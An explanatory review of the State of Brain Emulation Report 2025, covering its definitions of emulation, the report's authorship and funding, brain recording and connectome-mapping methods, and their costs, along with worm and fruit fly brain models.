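# The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 and its assessment of whole brain emulation

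## What the report is and what it counts as an emulation

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces both a brain's behaviour and the internal causes of that behaviour. Muir (2026) writes in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, that for decades most scientists regarded human brain emulation as science fiction. The 175-page *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the progress neuroscience has since made in recording brain activity, mapping brain wiring and building models from both.

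For emulation, the brain's basic unit is the neuron, a cell that collects electrical input from other cells. When the input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a millisecond and travels along the cell's output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at synapses, where the pulse usually releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over time, a process called plasticity, which learning depends on.

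The survey follows five organisms, which differ enormously in size:

| Organism | Neurons (approx.) | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm | 300 | 0.002 (whole animal) |
| Larval zebrafish, 5–7 days old | 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

The neuron count grows about 500-fold from worm to fly, about 500-fold again from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. Much of the optimism in the report concerns animals with fewer than a million neurons, a threshold between the fly and the mouse. The report covers these five animals because most of the relevant research uses them, and it acknowledges leaving out bees, ants, rats, marmosets and macaques. The worm fits the group slightly awkwardly because only a few of its neurons seem to spike, while many pass on smoothly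 graded signals instead.

The report updates *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when the subject was almost entirely theoretical. Nobody knew how much biological detail a model would need, so their estimates of the computing power required to emulate a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Computers have improved greatly since then, but Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirement radically uncertain, for the same reason.

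### Authors, money and interests

Maximilian Schons, a physician, led the project. On the project page for *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, he recounts that he and Isaak Freeman, a doctoral student at MIT, set out in November 2024 to write an article about brain emulation and found that they lacked the basis for half their claims. The article grew into the report. Niccolò Zanichelli, a computational biologist, shares first authorship with Schons, and he, Schons and Freeman did the research for the first draft. Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov gave guidance throughout. Shiu modeled the fruit fly brain from its connectome while at Berkeley, and Arkhipov has led work on mouse brain models at the Allen Institute.

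The project drew heavily on interviews. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay for general readers, Schons counts more than 3,500 hours of research and conversations with over 50 researchers. The project page credits 41 outside contributors. The authors thank Sandberg, among others, and the project page quotes him calling the report the most useful quantitative update of the roadmap he has seen. He knows the subject well but is hardly a detached reviewer.

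The title page names one funder, the Fieldcrest Foundation. The notes at the end add the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, and state that the money went to Freeman, Schons and Zanichelli. The project page instead lists Fieldcrest Ventures, the Foresight Institute and MxSchons GmbH as funders. MxSchons GmbH is Schons's own company, and it coordinated the work and administered the authors' funds. The authors declared this tie in the version they launched in January 2026 but not in the earlier preprint.

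Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems, which is trying to emulate the fruit fly brain, according to *What is brain emulation*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio. The preprint closes by recommending work on small animals, including the fruit fly, and reliable long-term funding for specialised startups, so Shiu could gain if funders take the advice. The authors have published their data and calculations, which lets outsiders check the numbers, but the judgement about where money should go is harder to check. They also disclose that they used language models to search the literature, extract data from papers and write parts of the first draft, which they then checked and edited.

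Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 when related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. They call these figures rough and say they hope to recruit more people.

### Simulation and emulation

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 follows the 2008 roadmap in distinguishing "simulation" from "emulation", words that are nearly interchangeable in everyday use. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal process that produced them. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of physical detail.

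The report gives the example of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, trained on everything a person has written in a diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can produce new entries with the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from whatever physical trace it left there, or find that there was none.

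A diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have written the same pages. Training on the diary selects a model that fits those pages, but the model need not match the writer in other respects. A longer diary would rule out more of the possible brains, but The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 predicts that imitation will break down on questions the text doesn't cover.

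The use of "emulation" and "simulation" varies across the literature, even among people close to the project. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe an emulation as a "mechanistic simulation" of the whole brain. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons calls language models highly successful brain simulations, but in the companion essay he denies that they are brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The guide is right under the survey's own definition, which requires a simulation to match only outputs.

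The definition also includes the phrase "at a chosen level", so whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the level someone picks. For example, a model can reproduce the causes of behaviour at the level of whole neurons firing and leave out the molecular activity inside them. If the chosen level were coarse enough, almost any model would count, so the definition needs a minimum level of detail.

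### The minimal brain emulation

The report uses the term "minimal brain emulation" for the simplest model it counts as an emulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website of the launched version, such a model must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, represent the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale of spiking. A point neuron, the simplest spiking model in common use, treats the whole cell as a single spot that adds up its inputs and fires when they cross a threshold. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell into sections, each with its own voltage, and so captures some of the computation in the cell's branches.

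These requirements are part of a wider scheme for grading models. The table below shows the grades, in Schons's plain-language wording, alongside the minimum.

| Feature | Simulation | Simple bio-inspired | Complex bio-guided | Faithful emulation | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of brain | Tiny circuit or none | One area | Most or all | Whole brain, with virtual body | About all neurons |
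| Connectivity | Random | Simple rules | Complex rules | Wiring of actual tissue | Accurate connectome |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons | Many neuron subtypes | Diverse neurons and other cells | Diverse cell types |
| Neuron detail | Undefined units | Non-spiking neurons | Spiking point neurons | Spiking multi-compartment neurons | At least point neurons |
| Time resolution | No time steps | Hundreds of milliseconds | Tens of milliseconds | A millisecond or less | Timescale of spiking |
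| Plasticity | Fixed connections | Short-term changes | Medium-term changes | Full growth and pruning | Not listed |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator | Several modulators | Interacting systems with feedback | Not listed |

In neuromodulation (the last row), hormones, neuropeptides and other chemicals change how whole groups of neurons respond, often over seconds to hours.

A model can meet the minimum with crude neurons if it uses a real connectome and satisfies the other conditions, but it fails if its connections are guessed, however detailed its neurons are. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well a model's predictions match recordings from the living animal, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still predict poorly. The 2008 roadmap had suggested tolerating any error smaller than the natural variation in a brain's activity from one trial to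 the next.

### Whether an emulation has to learn

The report's list of minimum requirements omits plasticity, but other texts from the same project include it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the official short summary, defines brain emulation models partly by how their connections change over time. Schons concedes that there is no official list of components, but argues that any viable emulation must have a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems, and plasticity. He adds that no existing model has all of them. His guide also requires multi-compartment neurons and the complete growth and pruning of connections for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation.

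The hardware chapter of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 estimates the computing needed for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses point neurons, and the richer one includes short-term changes at synapses. Neither includes the lasting changes that store memories. The report notes that these models could form no new memories but still calls them emulations, so its technical definition does not require a minimal brain emulation to learn. Schons's more demanding standards, which are his own working definitions, do include plasticity.

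*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the survey's quantitative analysis as a "frozen-weights approximation". The term comes from machine learning, where a network's weights stay fixed once training ends. The essay separates brain processes by speed. Neurons respond to input within milliseconds, synapses adjust briefly over a second or so, lasting changes in synaptic strength take minutes to hours, and the wiring changes over days to weeks. A frozen model includes only the fast processes. The essay argues that such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and then drift away from anything the original brain would do.

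That is a fair description of the hardware estimates, but it reveals an oddity in the diary example. A frozen emulation of the diarist could in principle answer the question about childhood, if the copied wiring held the old memory, but an hour later it could not remember being asked. This may hardly matter for a study of how a fly's brain triggers feeding, but it matters a great deal for a model meant to stand in for a person. A forecast of when emulations will arrive therefore means little unless the forecaster says which standard applies.

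### The two versions

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, went through revisions into November, and came out in its final version in January 2026 with fuller data and figures. Several differences between the versions affect how to quote the report.

The preprint defined a whole-brain recording as one that captured more than 90 percent of neurons at once. The launched version defines "whole brain" as at least 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. No recording meets either definition, since the best reach around 80 percent of neurons in larval zebrafish and around half in the worm. The volume condition still makes the definition stricter, because neurons are packed very unevenly. In humans, the cerebellum holds about four fifths of them in roughly a tenth of the brain's mass, so a recording could capture 90 percent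 of human neurons and miss half of the cerebral cortex.

The definition of an emulation also changed. The preprint defines it as a model that matches the brain's internal causal dynamics. On the website, Zanichelli and colleagues add the brain's biological components, but they require only that the model "aims to match" these and the dynamics. The newer definition therefore depends on the model's purpose as well as its success.

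The January summary changed the emphasis of the preprint's closing recommendations. The preprint lists three field-wide problems: the lack of standard tests, ignorance of which biological details matter, and the growing gap between the ability to map brains and the ability to record from them. It then proposes two parallel efforts, detailed study of small animals and technology for mammalian brains. The summary lists two problems, treating the lack of tests as part of the question of biological detail. It makes faithful emulation of small brains a necessary first step towards larger ones, while work on cheaper wiring maps for mammals proceeds in parallel. It also replaces the preprint's explicit call for startups and focused research organisations (nonprofits set up to carry out a single engineering-heavy project) with a vaguer call for "integrated organizational models" alongside existing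 laboratories.

The January version is also more confident. It opens by claiming that neuroscientists are collecting enough data to emulate the brains of animals such as zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. The preprint describes current models as severely short of data, and the official short summary, though optimistic about small animals, describes the available data on the worm and the fly as scarce and incomplete.

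### What the authors leave out

In their preface, Zanichelli and colleagues exclude the ethics of brain emulation, its effects on society, consciousness, and whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality. They cover neuromodulation and plasticity only briefly, and the minimal definition leaves both open. They also do not discuss in detail which genes and proteins are active in which cells. Their computing estimates cover running a finished model but not fitting its parameters to data, because they consider the computing this requires too variable to estimate.

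Despite its preface, the report returns to personal identity when it discusses whether an emulated brain needs a body. One view is that a faithful emulation might need a close copy of the original body, because a person's motor skills fit the limbs and muscles they grew up with, and hormones and metabolism shape temperament. The opposing view is that people can lose limbs, or have parts of an ear or eye replaced with artificial ones, without becoming someone else. A much simpler virtual body would then be enough if the emulated brain could adapt to it, which would require plasticity. The minimal brain emulation has no body, but Schons includes a virtual one among the requirements for a faithful emulation.

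## Recording brain activity and mapping brain wiring

To build a brain emulation, researchers need an accurate wiring map, as well as recordings of living neurons to set the model's parameters and check its predictions. They record activity in live animals but map wiring in dead tissue, so the two tasks present different obstacles.

### How researchers record neurons

Electrodes give the most precise recordings. In patch clamping, a researcher seals a glass pipette onto a neuron's membrane and measures its voltage more than 10,000 times a second. This picks up every spike, but only in one cell or a few, and mostly in slices of tissue. Silicon probes such as Neuropixels carry hundreds of recording sites on a thin shank, and several probes can record up to a few thousand neurons in a mouse. They measure spike times to the millisecond, but software has to work out which neuron produced each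 spike. Each probe damages the tissue it passes through, so probes can't be used to cover a whole brain.

For calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons to make a protein, usually a version of GCaMP, that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, and a microscope records the glow. The method can follow far more neurons than electrodes can, but the glow rises and fades slowly. A common version of the protein, GCaMP7f, takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and another 150 to fade by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together.

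Brain tissue also scatters light, which limits how deep a microscope can image. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which scatters less, and they make the protein glow only at the focus, where pairs of photons arrive almost simultaneously. They reach 0.6–0.8 mm into a mouse's cortex. Three-photon microscopes reach 1–1.3 mm, but they are slower and heat the tissue more. Both kinds sweep a laser across the tissue point by point, so filming more neurons leaves less time for each.

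Light beads microscopy eases that trade-off. *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation*, a status report on optical methods, describes how the microscope splits each laser pulse into 30 smaller ones that focus at different depths, moments apart. This lets it scan a whole column of tissue almost at once and cover about 141 million points a second.

Voltage imaging uses a sensor that sits in the neuron's membrane and tracks its voltage directly, fast enough to show single spikes. The membrane holds few sensor molecules, so the signal is dim. Its brightness changes by 2–50 percent when the voltage changes by 100 millivolts, whereas calcium signals can change by more than 1,000 percent. Researchers compensate with stronger light, which damages the cells and usually limits a session to minutes. The glowing outlines of neighbouring neurons also overlap, making them hard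 to tell apart.

Both optical methods require genetic modification, so only electrodes can record single neurons in people. During brain surgery, researchers have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once with a single Neuropixels probe, typically for 10–20 minutes.

All these methods track electrical activity and miss most of the chemical signals that modulate it. Zanichelli and colleagues count working sensors for only 12–15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, while the worm alone has more than 300 neuropeptides.

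### The best recordings so far

*C. elegans* is tiny and transparent, but even the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, mainly because the worm is hard to film while it moves. Schons explains that its head, 50 micrometres wide, swings nearly twice its own width every second as the worm crawls, while the body bends into waves, circles and omega shapes. This makes software lose track of which glowing dot is which neuron. He writes that recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons, which seems too low. According to the preprint, Atanas and colleagues (2023) recorded about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, in 16-minute sessions. The head contains only about half of the worm's neurons, so much of the shortfall lies further down the body.

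The larval zebrafish is also transparent, and researchers can hold its head still in gel while its tail moves. They have filmed more than 70,000 neurons across roughly 80 percent of the brain, about once a second. With voltage imaging, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed 25,000–33,000 neurons at over 200 frames a second, though they presented data from only one fish.

The adult fruit fly has a smaller brain than the zebrafish larva but is harder to film, because air-filled breathing tubes run through its brain and scatter light. One team surgically removed the tubes and scanned the whole brain 28 times a second. But each point in the image was 10 micrometres deep, and a typical fly neuron's cell body is 2–6 micrometres across, so the team could not distinguish individual cells.

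In mice with their heads fixed in place, Manley and colleagues (2024) used light beads microscopy to film up to a million neurons near the top surface of the cortex, or about 1.4 percent of the brain's neurons. Microscopes light enough for a freely moving mouse to carry could record only about a thousand neurons at once when the preprint appeared. Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026), in *CortexCAM*, have since raised this to more than 9,000 by combining four miniature microscopes over 48 square millimetres of cortex.

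Schons also writes that nobody has recorded the single-neuron firing patterns of an adult animal's entire brain. This needs some qualification. In *Blazed oblique plane microscopy reveals scale-invariant inference of brain-wide population activity*, Hoffmann, Henninger and colleagues (2023) report brain-wide recordings at single-cell resolution in adult *Danionella*, a very small fish that is not one of the survey's five organisms.

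### Measuring the gap

To compare such different recordings, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded at once by the number of samples taken from each neuron per second. They cap the sampling rate at 200 per second (200 Hz), since electrodes sample so fast that they would otherwise dominate the comparison. A complete recording would sample every neuron at 200 Hz, which for a mouse means 70 million × 200, or 14 billion samples a second. The same arithmetic gives these gaps for the best recordings:

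| Recording | Neurons | Rate (Hz) | Samples per second | Needed for all neurons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | 150 | 1.7 | 255 | 60,000 | 240-fold |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium | 70,000 | 1 | 70,000 | 20 million | 290-fold |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 25,000–33,000 | 200 | 5–6.6 million | 20 million | 3–4-fold |
| Mouse, calcium | 1 million | 2 | 2 million | 14 billion | 7,000-fold |
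| Human, electrodes | 100 | 200 (capped) | 20,000 | 17 trillion | 860-million-fold |

The mouse figure depends on a disputed sampling rate. Schons says the million-neuron recordings sample each neuron about 20 times a second, or 20 million samples a second in total, which leaves a 700-fold gap. He rounds the total down to a million, which would make the gap 14,000-fold. The preprint gives a rate of 2 Hz for Manley's recording, although it also mentions 1 Hz and 6–10 Hz for recordings of this size. The safer estimate is a roughly 7,000-fold gap, based on the 2 Hz rate.

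In their short summary, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that data acquisition capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing a 7,000-fold gap would take about 55 years. The preprint reports faster growth for neural recording, about a hundredfold since 2008, which would close the gap in a little over 30 years if there were no physical limits.

The measure gives every sample equal weight, but a calcium signal sampled twice a second provides little information about individual spikes. It exaggerates the worm's gap, since the animal's mostly non-spiking neurons may not need 200 samples a second. It also doesn't account for how long a recording lasts, and even the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life, so they miss most of what it can do.

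### Testing what causes what

Recordings alone also don't establish cause and effect. If neuron A usually fires just before neuron B, A may be exciting B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Researchers can find out by making A fire and watching B, a form of perturbation. They usually do this with optogenetics, which involves adding light-sensitive proteins to neurons and then switching the cells on or off with light.

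Calcium sensors also need light, and the light that makes them glow can accidentally activate the neurons. *TWISP*, a paper named after a worm strain that avoids this interference, describes the usual combinations of sensors and light-sensitive proteins as poorly suited to studying a whole nervous system.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons, the largest such study in the worm. They activated neurons with light while filming the rest of the head, and recorded whether one neuron excited or inhibited the other, how strongly, and how quickly. The results differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Experiments with mutant worms traced part of the difference to extrasynaptic signalling, in which neurons release chemicals that reach other neurons without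 passing through a synapse.

Even a complete connectome isn't enough to determine how signals travel through a nervous system. The mismatch between wiring and signalling may be smaller in other animals, since Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the worm *C. elegans* has unusual forms of signalling that may limit what researchers can learn from it about other species. Modellers can also use perturbation data to check their work. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation whose makers stimulated its neurons one at a time and compared the responses with measurements from real worms.

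Testing every pair of neurons in a fruit fly would take about 20 billion measurements. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose testing only the pairs that share a synapse, which number around two million, or about 0.01 percent of the total. This shortcut depends on neurons without a shared synapse having little direct effect on each other. Randi's results give some reason to doubt this, at least in the worm.

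### From a dead brain to a wiring map

To make a connectome, researchers preserve the brain's structure by pumping chemicals through the animal's blood vessels as it dies. They then remove the brain and stain it, usually with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible.

Researchers then slice the tissue into sections 30–100 nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Some instruments instead shave thin layers off a block and photograph each newly exposed surface. Ordinary light microscopes can't distinguish details smaller than about 250 nanometres, and the thinnest axons (the neurons' output fibres) are about 50 nanometres wide. Mapping therefore requires images made of voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10–20 nanometres across. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each scanning with 91 beams at once, would need about four years of continuous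 work to image a mouse brain.

Software then aligns the images and identifies which voxels belong to the same neuron. It may split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one. Even rare mistakes add up, because a 1-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 images if each represents 20 nanometres of depth.

People correct these mistakes by proofreading. In 2018, researchers still traced fly neurons by hand, which took about 11 hours per neuron. FlyWire, the project behind the first complete map of an adult fly brain, started from automatic tracing and cut this to about 19 minutes, but it still needed 33 person-years of proofreading. A neuron in the mouse cortex can take 40 hours, because its axon is longer and has more complex branches.

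### Which brains have maps

The table shows how far mapping had advanced by late 2025 and how much storage images of a whole brain would need at 10-nanometre resolution and two bytes per voxel.

| Organism | Mapped so far | Storage for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About ten animals | 4–12 terabytes (whole animal) |
| Larval zebrafish | Several brains imaged, proofreading under way | 160 terabytes |
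| Adult fruit fly | One female brain; one male brain with nerve cord | 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 2–2.8 zettabytes (2–2.8 billion terabytes) |

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, combined images of several animals. Later maps of individual worms showed that as many as 40–50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. This is one reason modellers want activity recordings and a wiring map from the same animal, as in the zebrafish dataset now in preparation.

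The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a research consortium, and makes up about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains an estimated 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected only about 1,700 axons.

Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged the human sample, which surgeons had removed while treating a patient for epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which only 104 had been proofread when the team released the data. The preprint gives the sample's share of the brain as 0.00007 percent in its text and 0.000001 percent in its table. For a brain of about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, the correct figure is about 0.00008 percent.

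Compression can make storage a smaller problem. Uncompressed images of one human brain would fill at least an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, but existing software can shrink such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. That would bring a human brain down to around 20 exabytes and a mouse brain to about 8 petabytes (8,000 terabytes).

### The cost per neuron

Schons estimates that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The short summary projects that this will fall to about $1 by 2030. The trend is a weaker guide to costs for mammals, because it comes from worms, flies and fish, whose neurons are much easier to trace.

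Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. That is the top of the range in the preprint, which gives $400 for 40 hours of outsourced labour at $10 an hour, or $500–$1,000 for a customer who hires a tracing service. These figures cover only the axon's local branches, but they are for one of the hardest kinds of neuron to trace, so simpler ones should cost less.

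A budget of $1 billion would allow about $14 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons, or just over one cent for each of a human's 86 billion. Schons rounds these to targets of $10 and $0.01 per neuron, which have to cover the whole process from preparing the tissue to proofreading. If the projected cost of $1 per neuron held for mammals, it would be well below the mouse target but about a hundred times the human one.

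### Three ways to make mapping cheaper

Expansion microscopy replaces electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes. Researchers embed brain tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water. The gel swells and stretches the tissue evenly until details too small for a light microscope become visible. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction and traced its neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopy.

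Expansion also lets researchers stain particular proteins to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. Modellers need this molecular information to estimate what each connection does, and the greyscale images from electron microscopes contain little of it. The main drawback so far is that imaging expanded tissue is slow. Tavakoli's team imaged 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours, and at that rate one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. Imaging was slow because the team used a standard microscope. Faster ones already exist for expanded tissue, but they have lower resolution.

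E11 Bio, a research nonprofit, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to deliver the genes for 18 marker proteins into brain tissue. Each neuron makes its own combination of the proteins, which acts as a barcode. After expanding the tissue fivefold, the team stains for the proteins in several rounds and reads the barcodes under a microscope. If a slice is missing or damaged, software can match the barcodes on either side of the gap. In about 0.01 mm³ of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with the barcodes than with a single colour.

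Eighteen proteins allow about 262,000 combinations, so on average at least 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each barcode. Software may still be able to tell these neurons apart, because it can also use their position and shape. Delivering the barcodes may be harder, since even a promising virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20 percent of brain cells.

PATHFINDER, from Google Research, still uses electron microscopy but automates more of the proofreading. One part proposes many ways to join fragments into neurons, and another, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, scores how plausible each resulting shape is. Januszewski and colleagues (2025) report that PATHFINDER raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. If the gain carried over to the hardest mouse neurons, proofreading would cost about $5–$12 per neuron, close to the mouse target before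 imaging costs.

Schons's own figures don't support his description of such tools as algorithms that "eliminate human proofreading". He puts PATHFINDER's speed at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If he means hours of human work, as the comparison with manual proofreading suggests, the tool would save an enormous amount of work, but a mouse brain would still need about seven million hours, or more than 3,000 working years. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious, saying the result still needs validation on other datasets and kinds of imaging.

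### Why mapping is easier to scale than recording

All three remedies depend on fixed tissue lasting. A laboratory can divide a dead brain among many microscopes, work on it for years and add machines when it can afford them. But each moment of activity in a living brain happens only once, so researchers would have to record all the neurons at the same time, through the surrounding tissue and without harming the animal.

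Light scattering limits single-cell imaging in mice to roughly the outer 1–1.5 mm of the brain, and adding microscopes can't overcome this. Electrodes can go deeper, but enough of them to cover the whole brain would destroy it. Schons expects complete recording to remain infeasible in the near term for any animal with a brain larger than about a cubic millimetre. For humans, the preprint calls complete single-neuron recording "permanently out of reach".

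The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 is less certain about mice, but suggests that ultrasound, together with "neural dust" (tiny implanted sensors powered by sound waves), might one day allow whole-brain recording in an animal as large as a mouse. Ultrasound travels further through tissue than light does, and in theory high frequencies could resolve single neurons. But current ultrasound imaging resolves only about 100 micrometres, several times the width of a neuron. The genetically encoded calcium sensors used with it take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full signal, and researchers have so far demonstrated neural dust only in the nerves and muscles of rodents.

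Unless one of these methods succeeds, researchers will have complete wiring maps of mammalian brains long before they have complete recordings of their activity. To build an emulation from such a map, they would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how to do this in small animals, where scientists can measure both structure and activity, but the problem remains unsolved.

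## Building brain models, and the projected cost and dates

To build a working model from recordings and a wiring map, researchers choose an equation for the neurons and connect the neurons as the map shows. They then adjust the unknown values until the model behaves like the animal, and test it on data they held back.

### From equation to network

The simplest common equation for a spiking neuron, known as leaky integrate-and-fire, tracks only the voltage *u* across the cell's membrane:

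τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *R* is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage *u* leaks back to its resting level, u_rest. When *u* crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and its voltage resets. A computer needs only 4–40 arithmetic operations to simulate a millisecond of the neuron's activity, but the equation can't produce the bursts of spikes that many real neurons fire.

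The Hodgkin–Huxley model is more realistic because it also simulates the channels that let sodium and potassium ions through the membrane. It takes from a few hundred to more than a thousand operations per millisecond. Modellers can join several of these models into one multi-compartment neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that two to five compartments will often be enough, although some models use thousands.

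The connectome shows which neurons to connect, and the number of synapses between two neurons roughly indicates how strongly one affects the other. It doesn't show each neuron's firing threshold, how fast its voltage leaks, or how long each synapse's effect lasts. Modellers must find these values, called parameters, in other ways. Schons estimates that a simple model neuron and its synapses have 100–10,000 parameters. At 10,000 per neuron, a mouse brain model would have 700 billion parameters, close to the trillion or so in the largest AI models of late 2025.

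### Why a good fit can mislead

Modellers used to adjust parameters by hand until the model's output looked right. Many now use genetic algorithms, which try many settings, keep the best and recombine them. Newer software uses gradient descent, which is also used to train modern AI. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the mismatch between the model's output and the recordings, then adjusts all the parameters together.

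But very different settings can fit the same recordings. Suppose neuron C receives input from A and B, which always fire together. The recordings show the combined strength of the two connections but not the strength of each. If the total is 10, then 5 and 5 fits as well as 8 and 2, or even 12 and −2, which would make B inhibitory. Longer recordings won't help as long as A and B keep firing together. An experimenter can find the strength of each connection by activating A alone, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues emphasize perturbation so strongly.

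Something similar happened with a model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute. Billeh and colleagues (2020) built it from about 52,000 detailed neurons and tuned it to match firing rates in living mice. Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) then found that it didn't match a different measurement, the pattern of electric current across the layers of the cortex. They improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas, so the original model had produced realistic firing rates even though at least some of its connections were wrong.

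Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend several tests. A model should predict neural activity that its makers didn't use to build it, respond correctly when they switch neurons on or off, and behave like the animal when it controls a virtual body. Zador and colleagues (2023) call the last test an "embodied Turing test", which a model passes if observers can't tell its behaviour from the real animal's.

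Realistic behaviour alone is weak evidence that a model works like a brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fruit fly that walks, flies and makes rapid turns much like a real one, without modelling a fly's brain. An ordinary artificial neural network learned to control it by trial and error and by imitating recordings of real flies.

### Worm models

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate *C. elegans* from its ion channels up to its muscles and body. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's channels, so the team borrowed values from other species. Signals in the model travel from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the virtual worm can crawl but can't respond to what it touches or smells.

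BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes the loop between brain, body and surroundings. Its virtual worm senses a simulated chemical and zigzags towards it, using 96 muscles. The model represents each neuron in fine detail but covers only 136 of the worm's 300 or so, too few for a minimal brain emulation. The team checked five neuron models against electrical recordings and based the rest on these five, according to each neuron's function. They also let software set the synapses' properties without strictly requiring a match with the known chemical transmitters. Many settings could therefore produce the right activity through mechanisms the real worm doesn't use.

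Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each neuron's next value from its recent activity, without modeling the underlying biology. The predictions remained accurate for 20–30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each, or up to roughly 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57.

From this trend, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take 30 times as much data, or data from roughly 8,400 worms. The figure follows if a prediction nine times longer needs an error nine times smaller. That may be too optimistic, because small errors can grow as a prediction runs on. Elsewhere in the preprint, Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that "almost an order of magnitude" more data is needed, which is less than ten times as much. Even a model that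 predicted perfectly would be a simulation, not an emulation, as the report defines those terms.

Schons blames the lack of a convincing digital worm on a shortage of data for setting the model's parameters. Computing power doesn't explain it. He notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has.

### The fruit fly model

Shiu and colleagues (2024) built the model that comes closest to a minimal brain emulation. It connects more than 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons through over 50 million synapses, following the FlyWire connectome. The team used each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. Each connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by one value used throughout the brain.

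That value was the only parameter they had to fit, and they chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They then activated other taste neurons, and touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that trigger grooming, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. The model also showed that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

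This is impressive for a model with one fitted parameter, and it suggests that wiring determines much of how these circuits behave. But feeding and grooming are among the fly's best-understood behaviours, and the model was also calibrated on the sugar pathway. A companion study offers stronger support because it used the model to identify circuits that make a walking fly stop.

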